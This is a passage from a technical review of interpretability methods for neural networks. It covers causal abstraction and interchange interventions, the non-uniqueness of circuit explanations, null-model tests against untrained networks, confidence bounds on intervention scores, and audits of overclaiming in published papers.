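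Researchers also can't assume that a related network uses the same circuit. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small number of heads that affect the output directly, but some of them did not attend to either name. Networks of the same size can differ too, since Pythia-160m's circuit varied from one training run to another.

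## A small XOR network: many explanations that pass the same tests

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form more than 10⁴³ subsets, so nobody can check whether another circuit explains the indirect-object task as well as the published one. In a network with a handful of neurons, researchers can try every subset. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on logic problems. Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, A and B, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Even for this task, they found thousands of explanations that passed their tests.

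### Swapping a value in the algorithm and in the network

One algorithm for XOR has two steps. It first computes OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND, which is 1 if both are. It then returns 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Here is a small network that might implement it:

- h₁ = A + B
- h₂ = A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- y = h₁ − 2h₂, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise

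| Input (A, B) | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The proposed explanation is that h₂ carries AND and h₁ carries OR, where h₁ is 0 when OR is 0 and either 1 or 2 when OR is 1. We can test the claim about AND by running the network on one input, the base, and replacing h₂ with its value on another input, the source. Let the base be (1, 0) and the source (1, 1).

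- In the algorithm, the base gives OR = 1 and AND = 0, so the output is 1. Copying AND = 1 from the source changes the output to 0.
- In the network, the base gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 1. Copying h₂ = 1 from the source gives y = 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0.

The two agree. This paired swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm determines in advance what the output should become.

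Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree. With n possible inputs, it is

(1/n²) · Σ [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap],

where the sum runs over all pairs of base and source, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. XOR has four inputs and therefore 16 pairs. Here the outputs match on all 16, both for AND and for OR, so each variable has an accuracy of 100%.

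Lower scores are harder to interpret. Only five of the 16 swaps of AND should change the output, so a neuron with no connection to the output would still score 11/16, or 69%.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond alike to all corresponding interventions. Formally, there must be a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

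τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this relation to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Their definition depends on which maps one permits.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each until it computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for explanations in the two ways researchers commonly use on large models.

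One way to explain the network is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. When every possible subnetwork was run on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. Interpreting one of these circuits means reading each neuron as a logic gate, with a cut-off between the activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. Each neuron's reading has to be consistent with the readings of the neurons that feed into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

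The other way is to propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 different ways.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of exactly one circuit. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates because, in the larger comparison, the researchers checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

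Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. But the decline stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of readings per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But they kept those layers to only three neurons each so that they could list every subnetwork.

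### How much do the explanations disagree?

Méloux and colleagues' detailed results for a second XOR network suggest that the totals overstate the number of true rivals. One of its circuits has 24 readings, two of which agree about every hidden neuron. In both, one second-layer neuron is 1 when the answer is 1, and the other is 1 when the answer is 0. The two readings differ only in how they explain the output, which copies the first neuron in one reading and reverses the second in the other. Both are always right on ordinary inputs. A researcher could separate them by overwriting one of the neurons and leaving the other alone, as with models A and B at the start of this report, but the search for readings did not include that experiment.

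The algorithm-first results are stronger evidence because they come from interventions. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched the second network perfectly, giving 12 matches in total. But these four are only two distinct formulas, each worded in two ways. "OR is 1 and AND is 0" is equivalent to "it is not the case that AND is 1 or OR is 0", and both versions use the same neurons. Removing the duplicates leaves two algorithms and six matches. One algorithm is the two-step one above, and the other adds a second check that at least one input is 1.

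Even the two-step algorithm can be mapped onto the network in two ways, because either of two neurons in the first layer can represent OR. Swapping either neuron's value has the predicted effect, so interchange interventions can't distinguish between the two explanations. A preference for simplicity can't either, since both use the same number of neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case where exchanging two minimal explanations corresponds to a symmetry of the model. Any rule for choosing one of them would have to treat identical parts differently.

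### When the map can be any function

In these tests, each variable corresponded to whole neurons. Large networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations before swapping them. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the activations. The researcher rotates the activations for both inputs, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

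Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. This holds for swaps of values that real inputs produce, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
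- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

XOR shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network computes XOR correctly on all four inputs without computing AND anywhere. Each input still produces its own pattern of activations, so a flexible enough map can turn each pattern into two coordinates, the value of AND for that input and a label that identifies the input.

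Copying AND = 1 from (1, 1) into (1, 0) gives the combination "AND = 1, input (1, 0)", which matches no pattern that the network produces. The map still has to turn this combination back into activations, and its designer can choose any unused pattern that makes the network output 0, as the algorithm requires. The same trick works for every other swap. The explanation therefore passes the test perfectly, even though the map performs the computation attributed to the network.

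Sutter and colleagues then tried to train such maps. Their main task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects within each pair are the same in both pairs or different in both. In a network trained on this task, rotations found the intermediate variables well in early layers but much less well in the third. A flexible non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate in every layer. So a conclusion about where the network stores a variable can depend on the choice of map.

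They also tested untrained networks, whose weights were still random. On the matching task, the most flexible map reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80%. On the indirect-object task, flexible maps reached 100% in untrained Pythia language models, for an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the order of the names. The maps also aligned this algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

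These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. But a third algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first object and computes the rest in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small.

The "non-linear representation dilemma" of the title is that a restricted map may miss information the network stores in a more complicated form, while an unrestricted map can make any explanation succeed. Researchers who use probes face a similar choice between simple and flexible probes.

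### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs that aren't in the table. To check this on the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on sentences with different names.

This is a useful test, but it matters which inputs are new. The maps that reached 100% on untrained models were also tested on sentences outside their training data. Those sentences contained names from the training data, so a map could pass without capturing anything about how the network handles names in general.

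### Restricting the map

Another response is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues use a four-input circuit to illustrate why some limit is needed. The circuit computes in a single step whether the first pair and the second pair match in the sense above. It also records whether the first two inputs are equal, but doesn't use that record.

With a permissive map, this circuit still counts as implementing the algorithm that compares each pair separately and then compares the results. The map defines the result for the second pair as whatever value makes the record consistent with the final answer. But to "set" the result for the first pair, a researcher would have to replace the function that computes the final answer, which is hardly an intervention on an intermediate step.

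Some evidence suggests that linear maps are a reasonable limit. Geiger and colleagues report that no group of neurons in a trained network matched the variables of the pair-comparing algorithm, but that a rotation was enough to find them. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps on the indirect-object task rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

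However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store information non-linearly. The direction of an activation encodes the symbol and the activation's size encodes the position in the sequence, which a researcher who only tried rotations would miss.

Linear maps can also find mechanisms that don't exist. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the rule that a verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, as in "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English should follow this rule, but they found a linear map for which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb in Pythia-1b.

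Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, g and n, where g is −1 for men and 1 for women. The model chooses a plural verb whenever n is above 0, so g has no effect on the verb. The man and the woman are both singular subjects, so n = −1 for both. The same activations can be described with the coordinates u = g and w = n − 2g. For the man, u = −1 and w = 1. Copying u = 1 from the woman while keeping w at 1 gives n = w + 2u = 3, so the model writes "are". In the new coordinates, changing u while holding w fixed also changes n, even though u only reflects gender.

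Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction worked similarly, but it needed a dormant unit, whereas here both numbers can have ordinary functions elsewhere in the model. Sutter and colleagues prove that linear maps can make such connections whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

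Unlike the gender rule, their second example is an explanation that researchers had taken seriously. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a "carry the one" variable, which is 1 because 7 + 4 is more than 9. If it does, replacing that 1 with a 0 copied from a sum that needs no carrying should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible map, which also applies a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, found one that worked.

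The researchers then deleted those two coordinates. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, close to the 99.1% average after deleting random pairs of coordinates. So the coordinates can affect the answer, but the model hardly needs them for addition. The test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network may compensate for a deletion, as GPT-2's backup heads do.

The arrangement of the activations is further evidence. Activations for sums with and without carrying differed along one direction, while the answer shifted by ten along a perpendicular direction. In subject-verb agreement, where the model does need information about whether the subject is plural, the corresponding directions weren't perpendicular.

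In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) suggest tightening the definition instead. Their stricter version requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to a part of the network, in addition to the usual agreement under interventions. They leave open how often typical explanations would meet it.

### Finding the inputs where an explanation holds

An explanation with an accuracy of 78% might be slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method to distinguish these cases. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are statements about the input that are each true half the time. They found a location in one of the middle layers that seemed to carry the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%.

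They then linked two inputs whenever swaps between them worked in both directions, and searched for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. "P and Q" was false for nearly all the inputs in this group. The formula then reduces to R, so a location that carries only R looks as if it carries the whole answer.

A calculation supports this diagnosis. Suppose the location carries only R, and the network combines the copied R with "P and Q" from the base. If the copied R is true, which happens half the time, the output is true, as the explanation predicts. If the copied R is false, the output depends on "P and Q" in the base, while the prediction depends on "P and Q" in the source. These two values are each true a quarter of the time, so they agree with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, close to the measured value.

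Li and colleagues added "P and Q" to their explanation as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which also led them to P. They eventually recovered the whole formula. This matters because the network could have used a different formula, "(P or R) and (Q or R)", that gives the same answers.

Any explanation looks good if researchers can discard the inputs on which it fails. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds using simple properties, such as whether "P and Q" is true, the boundary between the groups is probably real.

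### How Llama adds months

Explanations of larger models can still be convincing if they make predictions that rival explanations do not. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, so it might move six places around it. Or it might add 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

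The researchers first used distributed alignment search to locate the computation. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add, with more than 95% accuracy in both cases. Just after that part, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer began to work. The same happened for weekdays, hours and plain addition, although they had trained the maps for each task separately.

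Both explanations fit the results so far, but they predict different outcomes when activations are copied from one task to another. If the model adds normally, the activations for "six months after August" should contain the number 14. The researchers copied them into plain addition problems, and the model tended to answer 14. Across all such swaps, it gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting cases where it added an extra hundred and answered, for example, 114. It also gave different answers for sums of 9 and 21, even though both correspond to September. A mechanism that only moved around a circle of 12 months could not distinguish the two sums.

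Copying activations in the other direction also worked. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to questions about months roughly as reliably as it normally answers such questions. The success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of cyclic question.

The explanation accounts for some of the model's mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", copying the activations into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

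Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward part of layer 18. They trained probes on plain addition to find directions that track a sum's position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and other lengths suited to decimal numbers. Changing the activations along these directions also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. But they had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength, so other parts of the network probably carry some of the information.

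This evidence doesn't rule out other explanations that could pass the same tests. But there is no obvious reason why a map fitted to addition problems would produce the right month, and the rival explanation that seemed most natural led to a prediction that failed.

### Must an explanation be unique?

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that several explanations can pass the same tests. Realists hold that a trained network implements a particular algorithm, whether or not anyone has found it. They can accept all the results above and conclude that the tests are too weak. The two readings of the XOR circuit that differ on the output neuron can't both be right, and an experiment could show that at least one is wrong.

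Geiger and colleagues point out that we sometimes want an explanation that fits imperfectly. If a network compares pairs correctly except for one combination, an algorithm that includes the exception fits better than one that doesn't. But the simpler algorithm lets us say that the network made a mistake on that combination, and it may predict behaviour better in general. A realist who prefers the simpler algorithm therefore needs a reason beyond accuracy.

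*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true division into parts. Biologists describe the same system at several levels, such as ion channels or whole cells, and which level matters most depends on what they want to know. This is a good argument against a single correct level of detail, but it doesn't resolve the problem raised by the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

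Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control a system. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Interpretability has had practical successes too. Joshi and colleagues mention that concepts extracted from a network have helped chess grandmasters improve, and that adding a particular direction to a language model's activations can make it refuse requests. Neither result required proof that the explanation was unique.

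Some uses don't require a named algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work the same way without identifying how either works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether one network's activations resemble the other network's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. The score is near 1 if they do and near 0 if they don't.

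They tried this on 600 networks that detect whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Networks built on the same algorithm had high scores. Different algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with algorithms based on counting. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 models averaged 0.73 with each other and Pythia models averaged 0.92, while the average between the two families was 0.13. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. The language-model result is less certain because models in the same family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar for other reasons.

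Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on one set of tests is a poor guide to success elsewhere unless the evidence identifies what the explanation claims. For example, someone could use the carrying variable in Llama to change 91 to 81, but deleting it would not stop the model from carrying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that a realist who wants to find the true algorithm also needs evidence that singles it out.

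A question can be identifiable even when several explanations pass the same tests, as long as they all give the same answer to it. All 24 explanations of the XOR circuit give the same output for every ordinary input, so any of them can be used to predict that output. But they predict different results if a particular neuron in the second layer is removed, so an engineer who plans to remove it needs to test the removal first.

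## Untrained networks: explanations found where nothing was learned

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they report that 16 of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of tissue) were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest. Their threshold was p < 0.001, so each inactive voxel had about one chance in a thousand of passing, and about eight of the 8,064 should pass by luck. They also ignored groups of fewer than three voxels, a common safeguard, but this didn't solve the problem because the software smooths the images, which makes false positives appear in clusters.

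When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. Every major analysis package already offered such corrections, but in the full paper, Bennett and colleagues checked five journals and found that only between 60% and 75% of brain-imaging studies had applied one.

### Film reviews in a random BERT

A network with random weights can serve the same purpose in interpretability research as the salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced all of BERT's learned weights with random numbers, ran the network on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance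 on sentences it wasn't trained on.

A correction for multiple comparisons would deal with some of this. Activations from 300 sentences have up to 299 principal components, so at the 5% level about 15 of them should correlate with sentiment by chance.

The correction wouldn't remove the probe's success, because the probe also works on new sentences, where a lucky coincidence in the training sentences wouldn't help. An untrained network gives each word an arbitrary starting vector, but uses the same one every time the word appears. The average activation therefore depends on which words a sentence contains, and "awful" is more common in negative reviews. The link between activations and sentiment is real, and more data would make it more statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

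### Saliency maps

Researchers noticed a similar problem earlier with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. For a model that computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They randomised a trained network's weights all at once, layer by layer until none of the original weights remained, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024),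 the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM depended on neither the weights nor the training data. Such maps may look convincing, but they can't show what a particular network has learned.

Not all saliency methods have this flaw. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that do not modify the gradients responded to random weights.

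The choice of images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients highlighted the right object, and their maps differed clearly from a random network's. Photographs with a single prominent object may hide this difference, because a good explanation of the trained network would outline that object, and so would a map that merely traces what is in the picture. A comparison with a random network is informative only on inputs where the two networks should have different explanations.

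### Readable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained them on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
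- the same, but keeping the trained word vectors
- the model as it was before training started
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never had the same vector twice

To score a feature, a language model read passages where the feature was active, wrote a description of it, and then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on marked words in other passages. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. For the smallest model, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

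The control suggests that the scores depend on how well a description predicts a feature's activity. A random network that gives each word a consistent vector can produce features that respond to particular words, and "active on the word *bank*" accurately describes such a feature. The score is therefore correct as a measure of prediction, but it doesn't show that the feature resulted from learning.

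Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, they calculated the share pᵢ of its total activation on each distinct word or word piece, and then the entropy of those shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. A feature that is active on only one word has an entropy of zero, while one spread evenly over eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, though, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer.

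Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, each direction could move during training, but its cosine with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. They report these headline scores:

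| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Autoencoder with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results don't rule out substantial learning in the version with movable directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any learned direction perpendicular to the starting one. But the small gaps show that good scores on these measures don't require freely learned features.

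Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Comparing a network with null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a direct remedy: apply the same method to null models, which lack the mechanism in question but otherwise resemble the network, and see whether the real network does better. The procedure has three steps:

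1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or how closely a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.
2. Compute T for the real network, and for B null models drawn at random.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high as the real network's) / (B + 1).

The formula counts the real network as one of the B + 1 candidates. If the real network were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to take any rank, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest possible p-value, about 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100. If 3 out of 100 null models match or beat the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

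Twenty null models are enough for a single test at the 5% level. But testing every layer separately brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. With 12 layers, the simplest correction, Bonferroni, lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, and a result needs at least 239 null models to reach it.

The paper lists several kinds of null model and notes that they answer different questions:

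| Null model | What it keeps | What a clearly better score on the real network rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its inputs | That the method would fit arbitrary labels equally well |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | That these alone account for the result |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | The vector for each word | That the word vectors already contained the information |
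| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | That arbitrary directions look as meaningful as single neurons |
| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by that point | That the result was already there at that stage |

An unsuitable null model can make the test useless. For example, rotating the activations hardly affects a linear probe, because the probe can learn rotated weights.

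The test covered three probing tasks, with 100 null models each. The sentiment task used 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on BERT with random weights. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the later layers showed a clear upward trend compared with the random networks. A test on sentences whose sentiment depends on more than individual words might also have given a different result.

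For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. Other layers also contain this information, but much of it is available from the words themselves, as with "the", which is always an article.

The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. The null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly. At the last layer, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the random ones. The trained layers therefore contribute something, but most of the location information the probe used was already in the word vectors. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the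 later layers with all of that information.

### Stating which questions an explanation should answer

The same paper calls beating a random network a very low bar. If two explanations of a trained network contradict each other, both can pass. It therefore proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simplified stand-in for the network, and scoring its answers to a declared set of causal questions. The error of an explanation e is

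L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where the questions q come from a stated distribution μ, and D measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers also state which explanations they will consider. The task is identifiable if only one of these has the lowest error, apart from harmless relabelling. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme, as 1 − L when the questions are swaps and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

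The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. X is 1 half the time. There are four possible circuits, and any unit outside the circuit is set to 0. The table compares each circuit's error on ordinary runs with its error on a mixture of half ordinary runs, a quarter do(A = 1) and a quarter do(B = 1).

| Circuit | Error on ordinary runs | Error on the mixture |
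|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A only | 0 | 0.125 |
| B only | 0 | 0.125 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits predict the network's output perfectly on ordinary runs. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify the right one, because A and B are interchangeable on those runs. Interventions distinguish them because setting B to 1 always makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only A still predicts X, which is wrong half the time.

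This is overdetermination, as with GPT-2's backup heads. The paper contrasts it with underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, as when many probes or feature dictionaries fit the same activations. Its main remedy for overdetermination is to ask more varied causal questions, and for underspecification it is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only linear maps. Dropping awkward questions never helps when at least one explanation answers them all correctly, because removing a question cannot rule out any explanation and may allow more.

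The interventions that would separate the pathways were obvious in this example, but nobody knows in advance which interventions to try in a large network, where a backup pathway may be active only on some inputs.

### How certain is an intervention score?

Researchers often report intervention scores without a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides one for any score between 0 and 1. If researchers fix the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the measured one with 95% confidence, which is ±0.03 for 2,000 tests.

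The guarantee fails if someone keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to get a good result by luck. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average, however often anyone looks. One way to build it is to divide the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. After 2,000 tests this gives a margin of ±0.07, more than double the margin when the number of tests is fixed in advance.

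A second construction is much more precise when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the scores will differ from m. Each score s multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(s − m), where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing s. If the true average is m, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rejects any m at which the gambler reaches $20. If every score were 0.972, a gambler betting against m = 0.90 with the maximum stake of 0.5 would multiply the money by 1.036 each time and reach $20 after 85 scores.

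In the paper's experiment on the indirect-object task, the researchers restored a circuit's activations in a corrupted run and scored the circuit by the share of the original behaviour that came back. A circuit of 13 heads scored 0.972 on average. The betting method took 102 tests to confirm a value of at least 0.90, while the simpler confidence sequence took 1,875.

A circuit of only three name movers also averaged 0.964, and the method confirmed after 110 tests that its score exceeds 0.90. This doesn't mean that three heads do the whole task, because a name mover's activations already contain the results of the earlier heads' work, so restoring them also restores the answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* acknowledges that its method makes the estimate of a score reliable but can't show that the score captures the mechanism.

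The score also depends on which interventions researchers include. In a digit-recognition network, the paper tested a simplified version that kept 256 of one layer's 512 units. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the original and simplified networks agreed 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, they agreed 69% of the time. Calling the simplified network "faithful" therefore means little without the swap rate.

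### Two audits of published claims

In 2026, two groups examined how well the claims in interpretability papers match their evidence. Lin and Liu closely read ten papers covering four kinds of method. None had a section on its causal assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed to justify that step, and three did this to some extent. The other two kept scores and causal claims separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

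Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who again recorded no section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes from the original ten papers, which Lin and Liu hand-picked and only one person coded. The two coders often disagreed about whether an abstract partly disclosed its assumptions (agreement of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption.

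Some of Lin and Liu's coding seems harsh, because a paper can test an assumption without having a section named after it. They record no test that could have counted against the indirect-object circuit, but Wang and colleagues' completeness test did count against it in its worst cases.

In the larger audit by Joshi and colleagues, 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5%) could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The share was about the same inside and outside abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain this.

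Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made these judgments with human oversight, and people set up checks of 43 claims against the original papers. Seven language models then repeated the classification. Their agreement on how strong each claim was reached 0.56, below the researchers' target of 0.6. Joshi and colleagues report a gap in 47 to 54% of claims, depending on how one treats conventional phrases such as "the circuit". That range looks too narrow, because the same Claude model found a gap in only 41.9% of claims when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt.

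### A reporting standard and its critics

Lin and Liu want conferences to add a disclosure rule to their submission checklists. A paper would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
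5. discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

The practice of disclosing causal assumptions is borrowed from economics, where it has given critics something specific to examine, though it hasn't ended arguments about causes. In activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds null models, margins of error and a report of all the explanations that fit equally well, instead of just one.

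Both papers largely accept the objection that such rules would burden exploratory work. Lin and Liu's rule applies only to causal claims, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts research meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. The exemption is reasonable if readers can tell which kind of paper they are reading, but the ambiguous wording that Joshi and colleagues found suggests they often can't. Lin and Liu also recognise that authors might fill the required section with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that could actually fail.

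Another objection is that better methods will make the rules unnecessary. Saliency maps offer some support for this, since methods that don't modify the gradients produce different maps when a network's weights are randomized. But researchers had to compare trained networks with random ones to discover which methods' maps barely changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's flexibility, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Moving from correlations to interventions wasn't enough either, because researchers could still find algorithms in untrained networks when they used flexible mappings between the networks and the algorithms.

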